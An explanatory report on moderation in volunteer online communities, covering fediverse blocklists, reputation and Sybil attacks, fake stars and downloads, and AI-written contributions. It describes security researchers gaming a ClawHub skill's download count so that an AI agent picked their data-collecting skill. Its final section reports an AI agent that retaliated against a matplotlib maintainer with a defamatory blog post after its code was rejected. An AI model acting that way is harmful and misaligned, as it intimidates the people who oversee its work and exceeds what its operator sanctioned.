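Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied how defederation affects the people it disconnects. They identified 214 defederations in 2021 and 2022 from administrators' published lists of blocked servers, then looked for active accounts that had replied to someone on the other server in the three months before defederation. Their sample included 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers.

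The study matched each account with a similar one that had not been through a defederation, and compared how much each pair posted in the 13 weeks before and after. The matching matters because many people in both groups were posting less by the end anyway.

Accounts on blocked servers posted about 21% less than expected from the comparison accounts, with a plausible range of 11% to 31%. Accounts on the blocking servers posted an estimated 8% less, but the range ran from a 22% fall to a 7% rise, so there may have been no effect. The researchers conclude that administrators can defederate without reducing activity on their own servers. They may well be right, but with only 150 accounts they could not rule out a moderate drop in activity.

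The researchers also scored each post with Perspective, an automated tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful. They detected no improvement or worsening on either side after defederation, although some bans on other sites have provoked worse behaviour. One likely reason is that people on a blocked server got no direct notice of the block and no explanation for it.

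The fall in posting is weak evidence that defederation reduces abuse. The study covered people who had replied across the broken connection, many of whom had probably done nothing wrong. Some may have moved to another server and posted just as much there. The study also excluded accounts affected by defederations on more than one day, which probably removed the most notorious servers. Unlike a person, who may post less after losing an audience, a program will keep posting until its owner gives up.

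The case for defederation as protection is stronger, because a server no longer receives posts from the servers it blocks. One administrator told Kissane and Kazemi that their server had seen very little harassment since it blocked the worst offenders in its first few months.

### Who compiles the blocklists?

No volunteer can inspect 29,000 servers, so administrators warn one another. Two women on the fediverse, Marcia X and Ginger, started the hashtag #FediBlock, which people use to name servers and accounts they think others should block. The warnings vary in quality. One administrator described spending a dozen hours at a time tracing an accusation through deleted posts, only to find something mild.

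Shared blocklists save more work because, since early 2023, a Mastodon administrator has been able to block hundreds of servers at once by uploading a file. privacy.thenexus.today's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023), a blog post updated in 2025, explains how individuals and small groups compile the best-known lists. Most compilers start by counting how many other servers already block a given server. Garden Fence lists servers that six of its seven sources block, and it had 136 entries. Rohan Kumar, who writes as Seirdy, requires 15 of 27 sources for his Tier 0 list and then adds or removes servers by hand, which left about 380 entries. The nonprofit IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety) built its CARIAD list from blocks shared by at least 51% of its sources, mainly major servers, and reviewed them manually.

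Outsiders cannot easily check this work, because the compilers mostly keep their source lists private. Most individual servers don't publish their blocklists either: Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found that only 364 of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users did. Only 169 servers, fewer than one in ten of those examined, also gave reasons. The most common reasons were spam (70% of the 169), harassment or trolling (50%) and bots (47%), and a third of the 169 mentioned child abuse material.

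Fediverse servers also lack Hadfield and Weingast's "common logic", because their operators usually publish rules for their own members but rarely state what would lead them to defederate from another server. An operator who wants to stay connected may therefore have to guess what other operators will tolerate.

### Mistakes and appeals

A mistake can spread when an administrator blocks a server for personal reasons and a list compiler counts that block as a vote. One of the sources for Oliphant, a widely used set of blocklists, was a single-user server whose owner was uncomfortable with discussion of sex and romance. That preference was reasonable for someone running a server alone, but the blocks ended up on Oliphant's broadest list. An administrator whose server appeared on that list objected that it could harm sex-positive queer communities.

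Requiring several sources to agree helps if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a list has seven sources, each with a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a particular harmless server. If one block is enough, the server has a 30% chance of being listed. If six sources must agree, the chance is about one in ten million. But if six of the sources began by importing the same older list, one mistake on that list produces six votes, and the chance is back to about 5%. Some copying does happen, since one of Kissane and Kazemi's administrators had started with someone else's blocklist and could no longer remember whose it was.

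A strict threshold also leaves out servers that should be on the list. If a server's members harass only transgender people, the biggest servers may not notice or may not block it. IFTAS itself warned that CARIAD did not protect LGBTQ people or ethnic minorities.

Appeals are mostly informal. According to privacy.thenexus.today, when operators think a compiler has blocklisted them by mistake, they or their friends usually send a private message or email to start a discussion. They may need to use another account, since defederation also blocks direct messages. If the compiler agrees, administrators who imported the old list still have to lift the block themselves. *Decentralised content moderation* (Friedl and Morgan, 2024) points out that volunteers may not have the money to run a proper appeals process. It also finds it unclear whether EU law requires small servers to have one.

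Some compilers publish "receipts", links or screenshots that document why a server is on the list. Kumar does this for FediNuke, a shorter list of about 140 especially bad servers. Receipts let an administrator check a block before adopting it, but they can expose the people who collected them to legal threats. They also tend to miss cases where the real offence was an operator's refusal to deal with complaints.

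Moderators disagree about how much these mistakes matter. One of Zhang, Hwang and colleagues' interviewees preferred to block early because a wrong block is "not the end of the world" and someone can ask for its removal. Another refused to apply "someone else's moral judgment" to a whole community. Caution makes sense because lifting a block does not by itself restore the follows that Mastodon deleted. Mastodon's developers later planned to show users which connections they had lost and offer a button to restore them.

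All 11 server teams that Kissane and Kazemi interviewed had defederated from problem servers, but no interviewee was wholly positive about shared blocklists. Several would have preferred a feed of other servers' decisions that they could accept or reject one by one. This would stop many mistakes from spreading, but it would also bring back much of the work that blocklists save.

### Money and tools

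Fediverse servers often have more moderators per member than large companies do. Even the most thinly staffed team in Kissane and Kazemi's sample had one moderator for about 1,800 members, and several had one per 100. Meta had about one for every 250,000 users in 2020. But Meta's moderators are paid and have expensive software, while the fediverse volunteers moderate around their jobs and rely mostly on the tools Mastodon provides.

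In 2024, moderators could not close several reports at once in Mastodon's inbox. One administrator had to click four buttons for every spam report, and a moderator on another team described receiving hundreds of such reports. Many servers depend on donations, and setting up a legal entity is expensive. Some servers had used organisations that hold money for informal projects, but one of these, the Open Collective Foundation, was closing down.

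The shortage does most harm in dealing with child abuse images. Large companies compare uploads with databases of known images, but the suppliers of these services expect to deal with large companies, and some are reluctant to serve small groups in case somebody reverse-engineers the software. IFTAS tried to solve this by acting as a single customer for many servers. It paid for one such service and then had to keep explaining to the supplier that it did not hold any of the servers' images. The scanning was still not running when Kissane and Kazemi published their report in August 2024.

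Without automatic scanning, volunteers have to look at the images themselves, and they sometimes don't see a report until hours later. One server operator called a ten-hour delay "not acceptable". The law is also confusing. An operator in Europe pointed out that American moderators must preserve and report such material, not just delete it. Another operator's team did not know for a long time whether it was complying, until a lawyer volunteered to help.

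### How much could automation do?

Both of those operators spoke to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues for *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media* (2026). The researchers showed 20 operators rough designs for AI moderation tools and asked what they would accept. Most wanted software that gathers information for a human decision, such as a summary of an account's past conduct or an early warning that the same spam is appearing on other servers. They did not want it to ban people or permanently delete ordinary posts without human review. Several worried that it would mistake slurs that queer people use among themselves for abuse.

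Some made an exception for child abuse images. One operator already used software that automatically deletes suspected images, and accepted that it would sometimes be wrong. Another would allow automatic action only if a moderator could reverse it. These were mostly reactions to imagined tools, and people may judge a real one differently after using it.

In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2025) present and test FedMod, a moderation system that small servers have the resources to run. Each server's administrator labels 128 posts, which the server uses to train a small language model. The server then exchanges the model's parameters with two servers where people discuss similar topics, and averages the results. Each model therefore reflects other administrators' decisions, although the servers don't share the labelled posts.

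Tests of FedMod on posts from 50 Mastodon servers used macro-F1 to measure its performance. An F1 score combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of harmful posts it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for harmless posts, and a perfect detector would score 1. FedMod scored 0.71 for harmful posts, compared with 0.63 for models that each server trained alone. The scores were 0.73 and 0.69 for posts by bots, and 0.58 and 0.53 for posts that need a content warning.

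At the study's rate of about 7.5% harmful posts, a small server that receives 1,000 posts a day would get about 75 harmful ones. A detector that found 45 of them, missed 30 and wrongly flagged 70 harmless posts would score about 0.71. Other combinations of errors would give the same score, but in this one three in five flags are wrong. A moderator who checked the flags would read 115 posts a day instead of 1,000. If the software deleted everything it flagged, members would lose 70 legitimate posts a day. The operators' insistence on human review is sensible at this level of accuracy.

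FedMod might do worse in real use. The researchers had no moderators' decisions to train on, so they used Perspective's scores to define which posts were harmful. Real moderators are less consistent than Perspective. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels, the score of models trained on a single server fell by about 13%.

Sharing also depends on servers having similar rules. In another test, the researchers gave half the servers the opposite definition of harm, and the other half would have done better on their own. Real servers rarely disagree that much, but a server that welcomes nudity and one that bans it should probably not train a detector together.

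### Server rules about AI

Rules about bots are older than the current AI tools, and many bots are harmless, such as accounts that post weather warnings. Mastodon lets owners mark an account as a bot. In Bin Zia and colleagues' 2023 sample, 13 of the 50 servers banned bots, but the researchers found posts from self-declared bots on all 50. Some of these posts may have come from other servers, since a server's public timeline can include them. If so, members were seeing bots from other servers even though the ban on local bots was working.

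The account that targeted Maya would not declare itself a bot. FedMod learned to recognise bots from accounts that did, so its score of 0.73 is weak evidence of how well it would detect a bot pretending to be a person. Moderators do not need to know whether an account is a bot before removing sexual images of real people, because the images break ordinary rules against harassment either way. They would need to know to enforce a general rule against AI-written posts.

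Likewise, a moderator can remove a fake nude without proving that AI made it, but a ban on all AI art requires a judgment about each picture. AI-generated content was not among the ten most common reasons for blocking that Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found. Server operators may still worry about it, since Kissane and Kazemi's interviewees feared that language models would make coordinated spam and manipulation much harder to handle.

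Some servers, including mastodon.social, also forbid using their members' posts to train AI. This rule is especially hard to enforce through defederation. When a member of mastodon.social has followers on another server, that server receives a copy of the member's public posts and may have different terms. An AI company can collect the posts there, or read them on the open web without running a fediverse server, so mastodon.social may have no server to disconnect from.

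### Bluesky's labelling services

Bluesky, a social network that uses a different protocol, lets users choose some of their moderators separately from the company that hosts their account. Anyone can run a service that attaches labels such as "spam" or "AI-generated" to posts and accounts. Users decide which services to subscribe to and whether to hide labelled posts, see a warning or ignore the label. Bluesky's own moderators can still remove content from its app.

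On Bluesky, a labelling service's bad decision affects only its subscribers, who can unsubscribe without moving their account or losing friends. On Mastodon, one administrator's mistake can cut two whole communities off from each other. But Bluesky users also share lists of accounts to block, and privacy.thenexus.today warns that these can spread errors and grudges much as server blocklists do.

Labels also protect Maya less than they protect people who would rather not see the pictures. She could subscribe to a service that labels them and never come across one again, but people who enjoy them would have no reason to subscribe and could still see them.

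## Can reputation scores and vouching tell trustworthy participants from others?

Anyone who imports a stranger's blocklist, subscribes to a stranger's labelling service or downloads a stranger's model needs a way to judge whether that stranger is reliable. Many websites offer a reputation system, which collects reports of participants' behaviour and shows them to everyone else, usually as a score. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, explain that such a system should both tell strangers whom to trust and make people's future business depend on how they behave now. A score can do one without the other. For example, buyers can learn a lot from the record of a seller who is about to retire, but that seller has no future sales to protect.

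### What a good name was worth on eBay

eBay buyers usually paid first and then waited for the goods. After a sale, the buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay displayed the seller's positives minus negatives on every listing. One of the paper's co-authors, John Swanson, dealt in old postcards and had a score above 2,000, with a single negative. He made up pairs of similar lots, then sold one lot from each pair under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names with no history. A random device decided which was which. Because Swanson wrote all the listings and packed all the parcels, the quality of the service could not explain a difference in price.

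Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, and the plausible range runs from 1% less to about 19% more. Some of the premium may have come from past customers who already trusted Swanson. People who had previously left him feedback made up 24% of the bidders on lots under his usual name (counting each person once per lot), compared with 11% under the new names.

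Bad ratings had no measurable effect. The researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers to leave one or two complaints about each, then ran 35 more pairs. Sellers with complaints sold 14 lots, and sellers without them sold 16. Buyers had good reason to care, because in earlier eBay data sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and one previous problem had problems with 2.5% of their sales, compared with 0.7% for those with a clean record. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the details. They cite another study in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. Page design therefore helps determine which misconduct has consequences for the offender.

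In the deterrence condition, the premium is part of L, the loss in each period after exclusion. A dealer who sells dozens of lots a week would lose $1.20 on each by starting again under a new name, but someone who plans to sell one thing and disappear would lose nothing.

### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a journalist's account of a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and told its members an invented story. When they found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banned her too, she joined another. When last heard of, she was reportedly dying of AIDS. A similar deception led a group for parents of premature babies to start checking that new members really were parents, which some genuine newcomers found off-putting.

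Friedman and Resnick's model shows why suspicion of strangers is hard to avoid. Members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. If everyone trusts strangers, a member can earn 2 in every round by cheating and then changing names, because new names are free.

Established members can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means cooperating while the established member takes advantage of them. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1, by earning 2 instead of 1. But after changing names, they lose 1 to the next established member they meet instead of earning 1, which leaves them 2 worse off. If one member in ten leaves each round, the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the gain.

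The dues apply to honest newcomers too, and each meeting where they apply produces a combined payoff of 1 instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with a few malicious or error-prone members, no arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than dues do while new names are free. A model host that kept new uploaders out of its search results for a month would be imposing dues of this kind.

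The alternative is to charge a fee for a name. The site can then trust newcomers from the start, and the fee isn't wasted because the site receives it. But a fee keeps out people who would gain only a little from joining, and one that deters a student may not deter a criminal who expects to steal thousands.

### One person posing as a crowd

When false identities are easy to create, one participant can also use many of them at once to gain influence in a system that counts identities. This is called a Sybil attack. Suppose 20 honest people try a model and rate it 2 out of 5 on average. The uploader then opens 80 accounts that each rate it 5. The new average is (20 × 2 + 80 × 5)/100 = 4.4, and it looks more reliable because it seems to come from 100 people. Using the median would not help, because most of the ratings are now 5.

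Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) asked how members of a network could tell whether two distant accounts belonged to different parties without a trusted authority to vouch for them. Members could set each account a task that one party could not perform twice at the same time, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member could pass as 100 members. If the accounts were tested at different times, even an ordinary computer could pass the tests for any number of accounts.

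Vouching alone does not prevent Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. If a community admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like. If 300 honest members check newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the resources for only one account can present a different name to each group of three and end up with 100 accepted identities. Douceur concluded that a large system cannot realistically prevent Sybil attacks without some central authority to verify identities.

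A site can still make false identities more expensive. eBay let people rate each other only after they had completed a sale together, so nobody could leave thousands of ratings for free. But a determined person could buy items in order to leave ratings, as Resnick and colleagues did to plant their complaints.

### Fake stars and downloads

GitHub users can give a star to a software project, or repository, that they like or want to find again. Other people use star counts to choose software, and some investors use them to judge startups, so merchants sell stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. In one, an account starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else. In the other, a group of accounts repeatedly starred the same repositories within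 30 days of one another.

They found about 6 million suspected fake stars and, after filtering out weaker cases, 18,617 repositories that appeared to have run fake-star campaigns. Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated where they could help buyers most. In July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had fake-star campaigns.

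The method must have flagged some innocent projects, but 90% of the suspected repositories were gone from GitHub when the researchers checked, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that most were flagged correctly. Judging by their names, many were malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Of the remaining repositories that the researchers inspected, 23% were spam or phishing and 17% were AI projects, many of them academic papers or startup products.

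He et al. also found that fake stars attracted genuine attention for less than two months and then became a liability. That should discourage a startup but not someone spreading malware, since 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

Model hosts have the same problem. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository that copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and added a program that steals data from Windows computers. It was among the site's top trending repositories before Hugging Face removed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it had over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated", so they are a poor guide to how many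 people it infected.

The clearest demonstration that reputation scores can be faked involves agent skills, which are instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an AI agent to do a task such as managing a calendar. People share skills for an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a public registry, ClawHub. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes how the company's researchers found a ClawHub function that let anyone add to a skill's download count, with no login and no limit. They published a skill for email and calendars with hidden code that sent them the username and network domain of whoever ran it. After they requested more than 20,000 fake downloads, it became the top skill in its category.

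Over six days the skill ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities. The researchers did not publish a matching skill with an accurate count, so nobody knows how many of those runs were due to the ranking. When they asked an OpenClaw agent to pick a skill for email and calendars, it also chose theirs and cited the high score. Delegating the choice to an agent gave no protection because the agent relied on the same number that people did. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it in March 2026.

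### What downloads reveal about safety

Honest download counts don't measure safety either. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, notes that bots and automated software tests inflate the counts, especially for small models, and that a company can download a model once and run it on a large scale. It still finds that downloads follow the same trends as other data on use. Likes are only loosely related to downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.36 between the two across 66,909 Hugging Face models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

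A popular skill could be safer because more people have had a chance to notice its faults, but most skills get little visible scrutiny. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June and found that 78% had neither a star nor a comment. About 85% of the skills they could read contained signs of a sensitive power, such as running commands or using the network. Many useful skills need such powers, so these signs are a reason to review a skill but not evidence of malice.

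Automated scanners did not make up for the missing reviewers. ClawHub displays results from three scanners, which disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three checked. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience judge a sample drawn from 276 skills. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills that needed human review, and the worst caught 22%. About 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged also needed review.

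On a different registry, skills.sh, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills, but up to 9% of popular skills there had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as careless handling of passwords. On ClawHub, OpenSourceMalware found that a single account's malicious skills were among the most downloaded, with almost 7,000 downloads in total. A high download count is fair evidence that people want what a skill claims to do, but it only weakly suggests that anyone has read the code.

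Many developers say they already discount popularity. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 people who build software with Hugging Face models. Only 13.9% called download statistics critical to their choice of model and 8.3% called likes critical, compared with 37.5% for documentation. About one in twenty of those invited took part, and they may be more careful than most developers. Popularity can also influence people who think they ignore it, if a site lists the most popular results first.

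Trusting a plugin because it carries a familiar publisher's name is unsafe. According to eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, ClawHub did not consistently check that people publishing plugins under trusted-looking names had any right to use those names.

### Vouching for servers and contributors

Fediseer and Vouch rely on the judgments of named people. Fediseer, which began in 2023 as Overseer, is a central directory of fediverse servers. A server joins its chain of trust when the operator of a server already in the chain guarantees that the new one is not a spam operation. Operators of guaranteed servers can then endorse servers they consider well run and censure those they would avoid. A censured server's operator can post a rebuttal, and other operators can build a blocklist from the censures of operators they trust.

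Someone who sets up 80 servers to censure a rival will therefore achieve nothing unless somebody guarantees those servers. Douceur's objection still applies, because one careless guarantee could admit a server that then guarantees the other 79. But the chain of guarantees shows who admitted whom, so withdrawing the first one can remove all 80 servers at once.

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026 for open-source projects overwhelmed by AI-written contributions. A project's maintainers keep a text file of people they have vouched for or denounced, and software can automatically reject contributions from anyone they haven't vouched for. An attacker gains nothing by opening 80 accounts, because the maintainers do not count votes. Projects can also use one another's lists, which has the same benefits and risks as sharing blocklists.

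Vouch may be harder on newcomers than Fediseer. A new server without a guarantee can still exchange posts with any server that accepts it, while a project using Vouch may refuse to look at an unknown student's code. The student first has to persuade a maintainer to vouch for them, perhaps by describing the change they want to make. This effort is a form of dues, and it takes up maintainers' time too. People who already know a maintainer need much less effort, so vouching can favour the well connected over the able. Nobody appears to have measured how much abuse either system prevents or how many good newcomers give up.

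Another approach is to let each user decide whose judgments count. In *Federated Moderation*, a discussion among fediverse developers, one participant described how users of Freenet, an anonymous network without central moderators, share their blocks with one another. In such a web of trust, a thousand fake accounts can praise one another without affecting a user who trusts none of them, directly or through others. Newcomers are also ignored at first, because nobody trusts them yet. Others proposed giving moderators a reputation that would follow them between servers, but one participant objected to building delegated moderation permanently into the technology and wanted users to decide.

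### Reputation for AI agents

An AI agent's reputation is attached to its name, but its behaviour depends on the underlying model, its instructions and the tools it can use. Its operator can change any of these overnight. If an agent has handled a thousand bookings well, its operator could switch it to a cheaper model and it would keep its score.

Copies of an agent could reasonably share a reputation, provided the record was tied to an exact version. If two agents use the same model, instructions and tools, one agent's record is good evidence about the other, probably better than a person's record is about their twin. But if every update reset the score, updated agents would be treated as newcomers again, and some operators might delay security fixes to avoid that.

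Strangers can use a shared record to judge an agent, but the record will not discipline an operator who can launch another copy under a new name in seconds. A ban is most likely to hurt whoever earns money from the agent or relies on its work, which is the best argument for tying agents to accountable people. Silverfort, which sells identity security, recommends that "every agent must map to a human owner", mainly so that companies can control what their agents do. If public websites adopted the same rule, they could count a thousand agents with one owner as a single reviewer and apply a ban on one to them all.

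Tying agents to real names would also expose their owners. Someone may use an agent to ask about an illness, contact a journalist or look for a way out of a violent marriage, and a register of owners could reveal that. Friedman and Resnick raised the same objection to real names on websites, arguing that support forums for people with AIDS could not function without anonymity.

They replied that a community needs to know only that someone has not been there before under another name, not who the person is. They proposed that an issuer give each person exactly one identifier for each community, with no visible connection to their real name. Standard encryption can keep even the issuer from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Someone banned from a group could not return, but nobody could connect their conduct there with what they did elsewhere. Several support groups could also share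 one set of identifiers, which would have stopped the woman who moved from group to group.

Ford and Strauss likewise blame most failures of online accountability on disposable identities rather than anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each attendee receives one online persona. Holding the parties at the same time meets Douceur's demand for a test that nobody can pass twice at once, because a person can't be in two places.

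These schemes answer much of the privacy objection, but they need an issuer whom everyone trusts not to give anyone a second identifier or turn people away. People could also sell or lend their identifiers, and a spammer could probably find many willing to do so. If an identifier can't be replaced, a mistaken ban would be permanent unless it was reversed, so communities that adopted one would need a much better appeals process than most fediverse servers have.

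## Can volunteer communities keep out AI crawlers and AI-written contributions?

Most volunteer projects accept contributions from anyone under any name, so volunteers have to judge each contribution on its own merits. AI has made this harder because anyone can now produce an encyclopedia article or a bug report with almost no effort or money, while checking it can take someone else an evening. It is just as easy to send a website a million page requests, and someone else has to pay for the server that answers them.

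Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 2 minutes to generate a bug report with an AI model and send it, and 90 minutes for a volunteer to check it. Twenty such reports take their senders a total of 40 minutes and volunteers 30 hours. Volunteers spend an average of 9 hours for every real security flaw they confirm if one report in six describes one, and 37.5 hours if only one in 25 does.

The minutes are invented, but the two rates are close to those at curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026) reports on a conference talk in which curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that one in six security reports used to be right, but that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 was. Ninety minutes is probably too low, since Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) puts the work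 at "hours to days per issue".

### What curl tried

curl used to pay for security reports, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Some people asked a chatbot to find a flaw and sent in whatever it wrote. One report from May 2025 described an attack in convincing detail, but the function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the record of a debugging session was made up.

Stenberg first added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He tried bans, but a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, so L in the deterrence condition was close to zero. Public shaming deterred some people, but not enough. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

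By March the invented reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) gives a confirmation rate of 15–16%, about the same as before the AI reports began. Better AI tools are a likelier explanation than the end of the payments. People were sending about twice as many reports as in 2025, even though they were no longer paid, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same thing.

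Accurate reports turned out to be a bigger burden than false ones. If each report took 90 minutes to check and 15% were confirmed, the volunteers would again be spending 10 hours per flaw. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) counted three or four reports a week for a security team of seven, which would take roughly 5 hours a week to check. But his newsletter of October 24, 2026 put the figure at about ten a day, which would take 15 hours every day. Ignoring a real flaw because AI found it would leave curl's users vulnerable, as Stenberg replied on daniel.haxx.se to the frequent advice that he ignore "AI slop".

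The project therefore began limiting the demands on its volunteers' time. Since October each contributor may have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI. curl's disclosure policy asks people to explain a problem briefly in their "own human voice". From 26 October, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), reports of low or medium severity go on a public page, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Publishing a flaw before there is a fix gives attackers some help, but they would probably have found it with the same AI tools anyway.

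A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying back $20 if it proved correct. This resembles the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered for newcomers, and it would stop people from sending reports they had not read. But a reporter with a 15% chance of being right would lose $7 on average and need a 50% chance to break even. Even before AI, only about one report in six was right, so the fee would have driven off most of the honest reporters too. Stenberg told his audience that every way of limiting reports makes reporting harder for everybody.

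### Bans on AI-written work

Other projects have banned AI-written code altogether, partly because of doubts about who owns the copyright in it. The Linux distribution Gentoo did so in 2024, and QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, followed in 2025. Stenberg thinks the legal risk is about the same as for any code from a stranger, who may have copied it.

Wikipedia's volunteers banned most AI-written article content in two steps. In November 2025 they adopted a guideline, which Willison quotes, that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". This still allowed editors to have a chatbot rewrite much of an existing article. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced the guideline with a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite any article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*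 (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The rule has two exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces. Editors may accept a model's basic copyedits to their own writing after checking them, and may use a model to translate an article from another language edition.

Editors' workload helped bring about Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". A chatbot can write a fluent paragraph with five citations in seconds, but a conscientious editor has to open all five sources, one of which may be a book in a distant library. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*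 how its staff spot-checked newcomers' work, mainly to confirm that the cited sources existed.

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a week of discussion, but since August 2025 an administrator can immediately delete a page that shows plain signs of unreviewed AI output, such as a chatbot's message to its user or references to works that don't exist. Volunteers in a group called WikiProject AI Cleanup search for such pages and collect the telltale signs. Speedy deletion saves a lot of time when the author was careless, but it will catch fewer pages as models stop inventing references and authors learn to remove the chatbot's messages.

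That leaves editors to judge by style, and they can be wrong. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes a warning on the English site that some people write like language models. An editor who learned formal English as a second language could easily be accused unfairly. The German-language Wikipedia adopted its own ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds.

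Projects can avoid this problem with rules that don't depend on who or what wrote the text. Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it.

| Community | Rule | What a volunteer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | No AI-written or AI-rewritten article text, with two exceptions | Whether AI wrote the text |
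| Gentoo and QEMU | No AI-generated code | Whether AI wrote the code |
| matplotlib | A person must be involved and understand the change | Whether the contributor can explain it |
| curl | No more than two open code changes per contributor | How many the contributor has open |

curl's rule is the easiest to apply, though someone with ten accounts could have 20 changes open. Vouching tools close that gap, at the price of shutting out unknown newcomers. matplotlib's rule takes more effort, because a maintainer has to ask questions and a contributor can paste them into a chatbot.

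### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission under the human-involvement rule. The agent then searched for information about him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". It linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February.

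The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the ClawHub registry. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh argued that nobody could switch such agents off centrally, because they run on private computers and need no registration. He called the agent's post an attempt to bully its way into widely used software.

The agent had picked a small speed improvement that Shambaugh said he had reserved for beginners. He said writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. A student might have learned something from it and come back to help again. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

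Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a further post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh quotes the operator, who claimed to have barely supervised the agent, mostly sending replies of five to ten words, and not to have read the attack before it appeared. When the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God", but contained no instruction to attack anybody.

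It is still uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The speed of the research and 59 hours of continuous activity suggest that software did the work. But the operator has not been identified, could have sent the agent messages throughout, and may have invented the published account. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that AI safety researchers have an incentive to find evidence of machine autonomy.

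matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out, but the burden of enforcing it fell on one named volunteer, Shambaugh, while the operator kept the agent running for six days and never had to give a name. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent stopped being active on GitHub around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. It had apologised earlier but left its attack on him online.

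Herrmann and colleagues found that some people will pay to punish those who uphold a group's standards. With an agent, this kind of revenge takes almost no effort, and it can be persuasive. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to the agent's post. His estimate is only an impression of comments about himself, but a volunteer who expects the same treatment may well let the next submission through.

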